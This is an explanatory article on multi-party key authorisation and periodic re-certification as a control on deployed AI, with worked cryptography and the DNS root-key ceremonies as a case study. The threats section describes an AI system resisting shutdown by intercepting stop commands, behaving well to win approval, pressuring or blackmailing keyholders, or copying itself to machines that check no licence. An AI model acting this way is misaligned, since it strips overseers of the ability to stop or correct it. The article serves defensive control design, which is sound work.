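# Multi-party key authorisation and periodic re-certification of deployed AI systems

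## What the control is and which threats it addresses

Multi-party key authorisation with periodic re-certification is a way to control an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already in use. The system may run only while several independent people or organisations approve it, and only until their approval expires. Most designs for the control have not been built, though companies already use some of its parts.

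Suppose a company hosts an AI model in a data centre and sells access to it over the internet. The model has permission to run for 30 days at a time. Five keyholders share the power to extend that permission: the company's head of safety, the firm that owns the data centre, a government regulator, an outside auditor and a university laboratory. At least three must sign before the model may run for another 30 days. This example contains every part of the control.

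A keyholder is a person or body whose cryptographic approval counts towards permission for an AI system to run. A quorum is a rule that a minimum number of keyholders must approve, such as three out of five. Engineers write the general form as k-of-n, meaning at least k approvals out of n keyholders.

### One renewal, step by step

On day 20 the company sends each keyholder a file of evidence containing the results of new safety tests, a list of incidents since the last approval and a record of changes to the model. The file also includes an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software or model a machine is running. Without it, the keyholders might study one model while the company served its customers another. In the re-certification, the keyholders use this evidence to examine afresh whether the system is fit to keep running.

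The head of safety, the data-centre firm and the regulator are satisfied. The auditor wants another week of testing, and the laboratory does not reply. Three approvals are enough, so those three sign.

To sign messages digitally, a keyholder first generates two large numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that goes to anyone who needs to check signatures. The keyholder's computer combines the private key with the exact text of a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature and message belong together. If a single character of the message changes, the test fails. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one with today's computers, so a machine that stores only public keys can check an approval but cannot forge one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) relies on this property in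 a design for AI chips, so that a thief who takes a chip apart finds no secret inside it.

The three keyholders sign a message that amounts to "this model may run on these machines until noon on day 60". The message identifies the model by a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The message and its three signatures form an operating licence, which is a signed, machine-readable permission to run, limited by time or computation. An operating licence is not a legal licence, although a law could require a model to have an operating licence. Issuing a new operating licence before the old one runs out is called a renewal.

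The company then passes the licence to the enforcement point, which is the chip, server or service that checks for a licence and will not work without one. In this example, it is a program on the servers that host the model. The program checks that the signatures match at least three of the five public keys on its list, that the fingerprint matches the model in memory, that the machine is listed in the message, and that the expiry date has not passed. All four checks pass, so the model keeps running until day 60.

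If the regulator had withheld its signature, the company would have had only two signatures on day 30, and its servers would have stopped answering customers at noon without anyone giving an order. Engineers call such a system fail-closed, meaning that it stops when permission is missing. A designer may add a grace period, a set time the system can keep running after its licence expires, so that a broken network connection does not cut off a hospital. However, a grace period of two or three days also lets a system that ought to stop run for that much longer.

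The example combines two controls that can be used separately: divided approval, which prevents any keyholder from granting permission alone, and expiry, which ends permission automatically. A bank vault with two locks has divided approval but no expiry, while a driving licence expires but has a single issuer. Some threats to AI systems call for divided approval, others call for expiry, and a few get past both.

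### Expiry and the kill switch

A kill switch needs an active order to stop a running AI system. Someone has to learn that something is wrong, decide to act, and get the order to a machine that will execute it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what that person must find out: where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to contact them. Stopping an attacker who uses a commercial model may require blocking an account. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several switches controlled by different parties.

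A shutdown order can also fail to arrive. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that sit in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. Even when chips are not hidden, their owner ultimately controls what information reaches them and can block a stop message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore call a time-limited licence the only reliable form of remote off switch. An owner can block a licence renewal too, but that only makes the machine stop sooner.

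Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes a version of the same idea with much more frequent renewal in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). Each data-centre chip would need a keep-alive signal from the authorities. "Every minute, some message must come in," Nitzberg says, and without it the system does not operate.

For an ordinary hosted model, stopping the machines is easy. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." He worries that companies have little incentive to use one, because a shutdown would lose them money and put them behind competitors. A kill switch leaves the system running if a doubtful official does nothing, whereas an authorisation that expires stops the system if enough doubtful keyholders don't sign its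 renewal.

This advantage lasts only while signing is a deliberate act. Keyholders who face many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to check each one less closely, a decline known as approval fatigue. If they sign from habit or let a program sign for them, the control becomes a slow kill switch, because the system keeps running unless somebody notices a problem and intervenes.

Expiry is a slow way to stop a model. If the fictional model starts to do damage on day 3 of its 30-day licence, the licence still has 27 days to run. If the damage starts at a random time during the 30 days, the average wait is 15 days, plus any grace period. An operator who can reach the machines would therefore want a kill switch as well. Expiry is useful when a shutdown order cannot reach the machines, or when the people who could give the order do not want to.

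### Threats from people

An engineer at the company might want to replace the approved model with a version that lacks its safeguards. The replacement changes the fingerprint, so the current licence no longer matches and the engineer needs three signatures to get another. Stealing one private key yields only one signature. Petrie likewise proposes a quorum because a thief who held the only signing key could issue unlimited licences. Divided approval provides nearly all the protection against this lone insider; expiry only shortens the life of a fraudulently obtained licence. Neither measure prevents the engineer from misusing the approved model on the approved machines. An engineer who can rewrite the checking program so that every check passes can also bypass the control without a key.

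A company's own leader is harder to guard against. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system and starts using it to consolidate power. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom might refuse. Highly capable AI could do much of their work, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse.

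Divided approval restores some of those possible refusals, provided that the executive has no power over the keyholders. Five keys held by five employees add little protection if one person can dismiss all five. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent keyholders at once. In the fictional case, the head of safety is the only keyholder who works for the company, but the data-centre firm depends on the company's business, and the company presumably pays the auditor.

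If the keyholders are in fact independent, expiry becomes valuable too, because they only have to decline to sign. They don't have to uncover a plot, prove it and force their way into the building. However, the executive may still have weeks of permission left, and commands the staff who maintain the servers. The rule must also cover internal use, because the system in the scenario is the company's next-generation model, to which a select few have privileged access. A licence requirement for commercial services alone would not apply to it.

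The control itself gives a government a way to abuse its power. Whoever can withhold a renewal can switch off the AI system of a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign company. Expiry makes this threat worse because the government can switch off a system by not signing, without giving a reason or issuing a public order. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide regime of this kind would have significant potential for abuse.

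Their main remedy is to divide approval among states, and the number of approvals required determines which abuse is easier. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, no single government can stop a system out of spite, but any one of them can keep a dangerous system running. If every government must sign, each has a veto. A majority rule falls between these two. In the three-of-five example, the regulator cannot stop the model on its own unless it can pressure two of the other keyholders.

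Petrie and colleagues also suggest protecting users with a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that a chip will always perform, even without a licence. They compare it to a bill of rights. The list could cover small clusters of chips and models that authorities have already signed as safe. However, nobody could reliably correct the list later, so a model that looked harmless when it was added would stay on the list even after someone found a dangerous use for it.

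### Threats from stolen chips and stolen models

Stolen chips are the clearest case for expiry. A thief can keep the hardware offline and ignore every order, but the licence still runs out. In Petrie's design, the permission is an allowance of computation that falls to zero whenever the chip loses power, so unplugging the chips to steal them ends it. Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, applies the idea to smuggling in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). He wants high-end chips to carry time-limited licences and circuits that prove their location. Divided approval is secondary here, but it makes it harder for the thief to steal the signing keys as well.

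Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Requiring more than one person to approve access helps protect the weights from theft. The AI developer Anthropic requires two-party authorisation for access to its weights, as one of more than 100 security controls that it described in May 2025. Once the weights are stolen, an expiring licence won't stop the thief, who will run them on machines that don't check for one.

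Petrie and colleagues propose that a developer encrypt a model so that only approved chips can decrypt it. A stolen copy would then be useless on other chips. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security have built a proof of concept for leasing a confidential model to a customer the owner does not trust. Anthropic has published a reference design for running models inside hardware that protects data during computation and can attest to what it runs. Both designs are meant to protect the model or customers' data. To serve as the control in the fictional case, such hardware would also have to require a current licence from a quorum before releasing the decryption key.

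### Threats from the AI system itself

A model can become riskier after approval if its developer updates it or customers connect it to new tools, and researchers may find a weakness that the original tests missed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) therefore proposes treating authorisation as a continuing state. Authorities could suspend or revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurred, evidence proved inaccurate, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators changed their thresholds. Somebody must still decide to suspend or revoke, so certificates also expire, which requires a review by a set date even if nobody has raised an alarm.

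Re-certification catches problems because someone examines the system. If authorisation expired each month without that examination, renewal would be only a formality. Requiring several keyholders to approve makes a problem more likely to be caught if they examine different evidence. Five keyholders who read the same company summary will probably miss the same problem.

Renewal also comes too late for some harms. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the people affected by an AI agent decide each period whether it may continue. Supporters and objectors each commit units of a special currency, and a favourable result produces a signed licence for a fixed amount of computation, which expires at the end of the period. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is left to a separate safety limit that no amount of support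 can raise. The same reasoning applies to the five keyholders, whose refusal on day 30 can end a run of bad medical advice but cannot undo the release of a pathogen on day 12.

The last threat is an AI system that acts against its operators, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. Such a system could defeat a kill switch by intercepting the stop command. Under an expiring licence, it would need new signatures to keep running, and it cannot compute them without the private keys. Because more than one party must approve the renewal, it would have to steal several keys or mislead several people.

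Misleading the approvers may be easier. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, past behaviour is among the strongest signals that people use to judge an agent, so an agent could behave well to win the next approval. They say the central open problem of their scheme is that the system under approval could manipulate its approvers. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues for AI that engineers can mathematically prove is safe, warns that highly capable AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and that a small group with great power is an obvious target. Requiring a quorum makes the group larger, but it also lets an attacker know exactly whom to approach. Neither control helps if the system copies itself to a machine that does not require a licence.

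### Machines that do not check

The main limit of the design is that an operating licence binds only machines that check for one. When a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on ordinary hardware without the keyholders' approval, and no one can recall the copies. *Provably safe systems* describes how the weights of a Meta language model leaked within a week of the company giving academic researchers access, and then spread through a file-sharing network.

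Defenders of the control answer that the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Aguirre notes in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay, that ASML alone makes the machines that etch such chips and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them. A government that wanted a licence check in every new AI chip would therefore have to deal with only a handful of companies. This is a good argument about the largest systems, and Petrie and colleagues expect their scheme to govern only the frontier systems that use the most computation. They accept that determined groups will always find some chips outside it. A state with its own chip factories could also leave the scheme by making chips without the check.

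*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls roughly threefold a year. If that rate held for three years, a model that now takes a giant cluster to train would need about a twenty-seventh of the computation. Developers also compress capable models until they fit on consumer machines. The control can therefore delay the spread of a given capability beyond licensed hardware, which may be valuable, but it cannot prevent that spread permanently.

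### What is in use today

Divided approval is in ordinary commercial use. Examples include Anthropic's rule on access to weights and an Amazon cloud feature that lets customers require a set number of approvers for certain protected operations, such as opening an isolated backup vault. In both cases the approvers authorise access or a single action, but do not decide whether an AI model may keep running.

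The best recent survey on running models is Ansari's, which compares 20 ways of governing deployed AI with what Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer. Fifteen of the 20 have some commercial basis in production. The companies decide which customers get access, and they can suspend or cut off a customer who breaks the rules. They also retire old models on published dates, which somewhat resembles expiry, but the company alone picks the date. Attestation exists in data-centre hardware, but none of the four companies offers it to customers who reach a model over the internet. The survey describes seven means of enforcement, none of which is a licence that a quorum must renew.

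No developer has announced an AI system that runs under both divided approval and expiry, but some proposals combine the two. Aguirre suggests licensing a model for small amounts of computation at a time, so that a governor, the party with authority over the chips, can turn the model off by withholding the next permission. Aguirre adds in a footnote that the chips could require signatures from N of M governors.

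## How approval is divided among keyholders

The servers in the fictional data centre hold a list of five public keys and count valid signatures until there are three. Counting is the simplest way to enforce a quorum. With secret sharing or threshold signatures, the enforcement point checks only one signature against one public key, and a quorum of keyholders is needed to produce that signature. The choice of method determines who can later find out which keyholders signed and how hard it is to replace a keyholder who leaves.

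### Counting separate signatures

The licence shows each keyholder's signature separately, so any reader can tell who approved. If the model later causes harm, an investigator will know that the head of safety, the data-centre firm and the regulator signed. The investigator won't be able to tell from the licence whether the auditor objected or never answered the request to sign, because the auditor's signature is missing in either case.

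Because the enforcement point can tell the signatures apart, it can also apply a more specific rule than a minimum number of signatures, such as "any three, including at least one from outside the company".

To replace a keyholder, the operator deletes one public key from the list and adds another. On a server, this is a small software update, but an engineer who could edit the list without anyone else's approval could fill it with five new keys and approve anything, so changes to the list need a quorum too. On a chip, the update may be impossible. Petrie's off-switch design hardwires the public keys into the circuit so that nobody can misconfigure them. If five separate keys were hardwired into a million chips, a departing keyholder could hand the private key to a successor, but nobody could ever revoke it.

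### Splitting one key

In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. A three-of-five rule is more practical but still clumsy. It takes ten locks, one for each pair of people who must not be able to open the cabinet without a third, and each person carries six keys.

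Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine one curve of degree k − 1. The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0, and each keyholder gets one other point on it, called a share.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and the rule is three of five. Whoever splits the key picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and forms the curve

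$$q(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x^2$$

The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 17. (Real keys use primes more than 70 digits long.) At x = 2, the sum is 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The shares for keyholders 1 to 5 are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results, which gives 45 − 48 + 10 = 7. The multipliers come from a standard formula for fitting a curve through points and depend only on which keyholders take part, so they don't need to be hidden.

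Keyholders 1 and 2 can combine their shares to get 45 − 48 = −3, so they know that the secret is the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. All 17 secrets remain equally likely, so the two shares reveal nothing about the secret, even to a thief with unlimited computing power.

Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The signature is the company's and doesn't show which three executives took part. The device could keep a log, but then everyone would have to trust the log.

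The keyholders also have to trust the device that reassembles the key, because it briefly holds all of it. Anyone who controls the device at that moment can copy the key and use it from then on without the keyholders. Whoever originally split the key could also have kept a copy.

Adding a keyholder is easy because the newcomer just gets another point on the same curve. Removing one is harder, because a departing keyholder may keep a copy of their share. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new curve through the same secret and give everyone who stays a new share. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so a single kept copy is useless. However, the key has not changed, so three shares from the old curve still rebuild it. If three former keyholders have kept their old shares, the group needs a new key.

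### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets keyholders sign without assembling the whole key on one device. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST, which uses Shamir's shares but never recombines them.

Signing takes two rounds. In the first, each participating keyholder picks one-time random numbers and publishes a commitment to them, a value that fixes the numbers without revealing them. In the second, a coordinator sends round the message, here the operating licence, along with everyone's commitments. Each keyholder then computes a contribution. Slightly simplified, it is

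$$z_i = r_i + c\,\lambda_i\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the keyholder's share, $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier from Shamir's scheme (3, −3 or 1 in the example), $r_i$ is the one-time random number and $c$ is a number that everyone calculates from the message and the commitments. The coordinator adds up the contributions, and the total is the main part of the signature.

With the earlier shares of 15, 16 and 10, c = 2 and one-time random numbers 4, 9 and 6, the contributions are 9, 15 and 9. They add up to 33, which leaves 16 when divided by 17. A single signer with the key 7 and the one-time random number 19 would get the same result, since 19 + 2 × 7 = 33, but here nobody worked out the key. The random numbers hide each share from the coordinator. A keyholder must never use one twice, because two contributions with the same random number would let the coordinator solve for the share.

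The finished signature passes the same test as one from a single signer, so an outsider who holds the licence cannot tell which three keyholders signed, or even that there was a quorum. The coordinator can tell, because it selects the participants and can test each contribution separately. An investigator would therefore depend on the coordinator's records unless the keyholders also sign a separate register. This is a real drawback for a control meant partly to hold people responsible.

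If a keyholder agrees to take part and then drops out or sends a bad contribution, that signing attempt fails, even if two other keyholders are available. The coordinator can identify a bad contribution and start again with someone else, but the operator's own software has to detect when a keyholder stops responding.

The common claim that the whole key never exists in one place is true only if the keyholders generate it jointly. Connolly and colleagues describe two ways to create the key. A trusted dealer can create it and hand out shares, in which case the dealer has seen the whole key. Or the keyholders can run a joint procedure, called distributed key generation, in which each of them supplies part of the randomness and nobody ever sees the whole key.

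Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* explains that keyholders can also restore a lost share or refresh all the shares without changing the group's public key, provided that at least a threshold of keyholders take part. This would suit chips with a hardwired public key, because membership could change for years without anyone modifying the chips, though the warning about old shares still applies.

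Threshold signing is newer than signature counting. The FROST specification is informational and not an official internet standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its final call for threshold schemes in January 2026 (Brandão and Peralta 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). By November it had received 60 preview submissions but had not confirmed deadlines for the full ones. At least three of the previews are threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. FROST does not resist them. Signature counting needs no special protocol and works as easily with ordinary ML-DSA signatures as with any other kind.

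### One number sets two powers

Whichever method the designers choose, k determines how many keyholders it takes to keep the system running and how many it takes to stop it. If n − k + 1 keyholders refuse, only k − 1 are left, one short of a quorum. In the three-of-five example, three keyholders can renew the licence and three can block it. Under a four-of-five rule, it would take four to renew and two to block, while under a two-of-five rule, it would take two to renew and four to block.

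If any k of n keyholders can approve a system, any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a designer can make it harder to run a dangerous system only by making it easier to shut down a safe one. Shamir noticed that a suitable k gives a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block. He also pointed out that the shares need not be equal. If a company's president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing takes three shares, the president can sign alone. A regulator could likewise get two of six shares, but k would then be the number of shares required rather than the number of people.

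If a model needs approval from k of n keyholders to run, an attacker who wants to run a forbidden model has to steal k keys or coerce their holders. An attacker can also shut down a rival's model by destroying n − k + 1 keys, or by intimidating that many keyholders into withholding approval, because fewer than k would then be left to approve it.

### The odds of theft and of deadlock

Let p be the chance that an attacker obtains any one key during some period, and suppose for now that each key falls or survives independently. The chance that the attacker reaches a quorum is the chance of getting k keys, plus the chance of getting k + 1, and so on up to n:

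$$P(\text{compromised}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The term $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of n. If u is the chance that any one keyholder is unavailable when a renewal is due, the quorum fails when at least n − k + 1 are missing:

$$P(\text{unreachable}) = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, u^i (1-u)^{n-i}$$

The table uses p = 5% and u = 10%. These values are illustrative because no AI system yet runs under such a quorum, so there are no real values to use.

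| Quorum | Attacker gets enough keys | The same, with a 1% common-cause failure | Too few keyholders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.86% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

With a single keyholder, the chance of theft would be 5% and the chance of a failed renewal 10%. Requiring two of three keyholders lowers both, and requiring three of five lowers them further. Requiring all five makes theft almost impossible in theory, but about two in five renewals would fail because somebody was ill, travelling or locked out.

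The last column gives the chance of missing a single renewal. A company that renews monthly under three-of-five has a 0.86% chance of missing each one, and so roughly a 10% chance of missing at least one in a year, assuming absences are independent from month to month. That is high for a service that hospitals might depend on, and a good reason to start each renewal early enough for a second attempt.

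The compromise figures depend heavily on the assumption that keys are compromised independently, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If there is also a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that gives the attacker all the keys at once, the three-of-five risk becomes 1% plus 99% of 0.12%, or about 1.1%, roughly ten times the earlier figure. The five-of-five risk rises about 30,000-fold, to 1.0%. Five-of-five then gives almost no extra protection against theft, and it still fails 41% of the time.

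Once a quorum is moderately large, adding keyholders matters much less than making them differ. If five organisations use the same model of key-storage device, one flaw can expose all their keys, and if they answer to the same court, one order can bind them all. If they view requests through the same software, a hacker who controls what it displays can trick them all into approving a request, which is how thieves have emptied some cryptocurrency wallets. Petrie suggests mixing cryptographic algorithms within a chip for a similar reason, so that one mathematical breakthrough does not defeat all its protections.

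A single event can also make several keyholders unavailable at once. A 1% chance of an event that makes all five unavailable would raise the risk of deadlock under a three-of-five rule from 0.86% to about 1.8%.

### How the internet's root key is kept

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numeric address of a machine. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many check digital signatures to confirm that the answers are genuine. These signatures form a chain that ends at one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, manages that key through its IANA service.

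IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each signature made with the DNS root key to 21 days. About four times a year, a group of people meets in a ceremony to produce the signatures for the next quarter. The DNS root has therefore combined divided approval with expiry since 2010. It has no equivalent of re-certification, because the participants check that the ceremony is sound but not whether the root should be renewed for another three months.

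IANA generates a root key at a planned ceremony. Staff follow a script that specifies every step, outside witnesses watch, and IANA streams the event and publishes the recordings. Staff generate the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it internally. They then make encrypted copies for two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and seal them in numbered, tamper-evident bags. The key cannot enter service until every copy has arrived. If anyone loses track of a bag on the way, IANA must treat the key in it as compromised and never use it.

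Three of seven officers must supply the credentials that activate the module before it can sign anything. The officers are volunteers from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root file. Their smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and each officer carries the metal key to a box. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy. Officers can look it up if they forget it, but it provides no security, so protection depends on the boxes, the safes and the witnesses.

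Three officers unlock a module that does the signing. The module holds the whole key throughout, so this is not a threshold signature. The backups do use secret sharing. A second group of seven volunteers holds shares of the key that decrypts them, and restoring a backup takes five of these volunteers.

Whoever runs the building can drill a box open, so the metal keys give less protection than they appear to. Staff have done so for two officers who resigned. Kim Davies (2020), head of IANA, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace a root key once it knows someone has accessed it. This reasoning applies only partly to operating licences. AI keyholders can also replace a stolen key, but a licence the thief has already signed may keep offline machines running until it expires.

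### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th Root Key Signing Key ceremony, staff in El Segundo were installing a newer lock on a safe that held equipment needed for the ceremony. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) therefore announced a delay and noted that a complete replica of the site was ready in Virginia.

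A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the drilling triggered the lock's defences against burglars. Davies recalls the worry that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open and reconvene at some unknown date, but they stayed. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) records that the ceremony began at 5 p.m. local time on 15 February, which was 16 February in UTC and four days late by UTC date. It was the first delay in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

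Enough people for the quorum had been present throughout, but one lock had stopped them. No internet user noticed, because the new signatures were for April to June and weren't needed for another six weeks. The fictional AI company, which sends out its evidence on day 20 of 30, could also have absorbed a four-day delay, but not what happened next.

The 41st ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. ICANN spreads its officers around the world to make conspiracy harder, but this also made it hard for them to meet during the pandemic. Davies called the dispersal "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". Only three of the seven Virginia officers lived in the United States, exactly the number required. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that the board considered, as a last resort, ceasing to sign the root and asking resolver operators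 worldwide to turn off their checks. Without a ceremony, those checks would have begun to fail in July.

The board approved a milder plan, in which four officers posted their box keys in sealed bags to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles. Seven people carried out the ceremony in El Segundo while the officers followed by video and could interrupt. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that they produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three so that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them a quarter at a time.

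The emergency procedure worked, and ICANN was open about every step. But for one day, employees of a single organisation stood in for the outside officers who normally prevent it from acting alone, and they signed three times the usual period in advance. Any quorum for AI systems would need a similar emergency rule, or a pandemic could switch off every licensed model at once. An attacker would study that rule first, since faking or causing an emergency might be easier than stealing three keys. The conditions for using it should therefore be fixed in advance, and Davies admits that IANA had not defined its own very well.

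The ceremonies are also slow to arrange, and ICANN starts planning each one six months ahead. A company with 30-day licences would need twelve ceremonies a year for every model, so AI keyholders would almost certainly sign from their own offices. That would make them easier to reach in a pandemic, but there would be no witnesses in the room, and the keyholders may all rely on the same signing software.

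### Rotation, revocation and loss

A thief can keep stolen keys while collecting more, so a quorum becomes less secure the longer its keys go unchanged. Suppose the 5% risk is per year. If nobody replaces anything for three years, the chance that a thief holds a given key rises to about 14%, and the chance of holding at least three of the five rises to 2.3%. If the keyholders replace their keys or refresh their shares every year, the thief has to start again each time, and the three-year risk is about 0.35%.

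Replacing a key that many machines check takes a lot of work. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives three years as the ideal interval between root keys, but the last two each lasted about eight. According to ICANN, the pandemic delayed the latest change, and then new hardware modules required a new key. IANA abandoned the key it had generated in 2023. The replacement key appeared in the directory in January 2025, where resolvers had to observe it for 30 days before they could trust it automatically. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it.

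The new key took over signing on 11 October 2026. ICANN said the change went to plan, though it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry.

IANA publishes each new key long before it is due to enter use, so that it can replace the old one early if something happens to it. A designer of AI enforcement points could copy this by installing a spare public key from the start and storing the matching private key in a separate location.

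Revoking a key, which tells machines to stop trusting it, is a separate step from replacing it. The old root key is no longer used for signing, but resolvers will accept it until IANA revokes it, which is planned for 11 January 2027. Until then, a thief who had copied the old key could forge signatures that resolvers would accept. Like a kill switch, revocation also fails on machines that the message cannot reach. Under a three-of-five rule, though, one unrevoked key would not be enough for a thief to authorise anything.

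Keyholders may also lose what they hold, die or change jobs. Restoring the root's backups takes five of the seven shares, so losing three would make the rest useless, and IANA would have to rely on the modules that still worked. IANA therefore asks each share holder for proof of possession every year. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a guide for the volunteers, share holders also travel to a ceremony every five years to have their cards tested or updated. Those who retire hand over to a successor at a final ceremony, and IANA keeps a pool of vetted replacements. In a serious emergency, the volunteers may get only 48 to 72 hours' notice to appear in person.

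If chips need a licence to work, losing the authorisation keys could be worse than having them stolen. If an attacker destroyed every authorisation key in Petrie's scheme, the chips would stop working permanently, because nobody could sign new licences or change the public keys in their circuits. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, under strict physical guard. The backups could also be stolen, so access to them needs its own quorum.

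## How a system is made to stop when permission lapses

When keyholders withhold their signatures, the model stops only if the machines running it cannot work without them. In the fictional data centre, a program on the company's own servers enforces this requirement. This kind of check is the easiest to build, but an engineer who controls the servers can delete it. Researchers have therefore proposed putting the check out of the operator's reach, in a service that holds the model's decryption key, in the chip's built-in software, in its circuits, or in a separate processor sealed in with the chip. Checks that are harder to remove generally take longer to build.

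### Encrypted weights

A server cannot run a model it cannot decrypt, so the company could store only encrypted weights and leave the key with a separate key-release service. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes most of the procedure in a reference design for placing a developer's model on someone else's machines. The developer supplies the encrypted model and a locked-down software package. The data-centre operator starts that package on chips that support confidential computing, which hides a running program's memory even from the machine's owner. The chips produce an attestation of the hardware and software. If it passes, the service sends the key into the protected memory, where the package decrypts the model. The operator can run the model but cannot read the weights or the customers' requests.

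The service would also have to check for a current operating licence before releasing the key. This check would not stop a model that is already running, because the decrypted weights are in memory and the server no longer needs the key. The software package would therefore have to erase the weights when the licence expires. If an operator substituted a package that skips this step, the attestation would no longer match and the service would withhold the key.

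Encryption works best for a developer that distrusts its customer. NVIDIA's design is meant for this case and lets the developer keep exclusive control of the weights even when they are on the customer's premises. Encryption is much weaker as a check on the developer, which trained the model and may well have an unencrypted copy. Preventing this would require the chips that train a model to encrypt the weights before releasing them, which Petrie and colleagues propose as one use of their hardware.

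Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute tested the customer case with a proof of concept, described in the institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). The leased weights stay inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor on the customer's own machine. The model's owner gets reliable figures on the customer's usage and an off-switch that the customer cannot remove. The partners published the code so that others could reproduce the result, but warned that the system was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI, and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The off-switch is a kill switch, since the owner has to use it to stop the model, and only the owner controls it.

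Enclaves also have a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly found serious vulnerabilities in Intel's enclave technology, a history that Ansari (2026) calls cautionary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. NVIDIA has since built similar protection into its AI chips, starting with the widely used H100. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the main remaining limit was scale, because the protection did not yet cover many chips working together, as the largest models require.

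Anthropic has explored the technique for its own servers in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* and, with the security firm Pattern Labs, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that the model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all text that passes between its internal systems, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

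This prototype is the closest published counterpart to the fingerprint check in the fictional data centre. Keyholders could learn from it whether the company had swapped the approved model for another. But Anthropic runs the check on itself, and the published description includes no mechanism for stopping the service if the check fails.

### Two-person access to the weights

Laboratories also control which employees can access model weights. Anthropic described its procedure in its May 2025 report on ASL-3 protections, the stronger safeguards it applies to its more capable models. An employee who needs access must prove their identity with a physical security device, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

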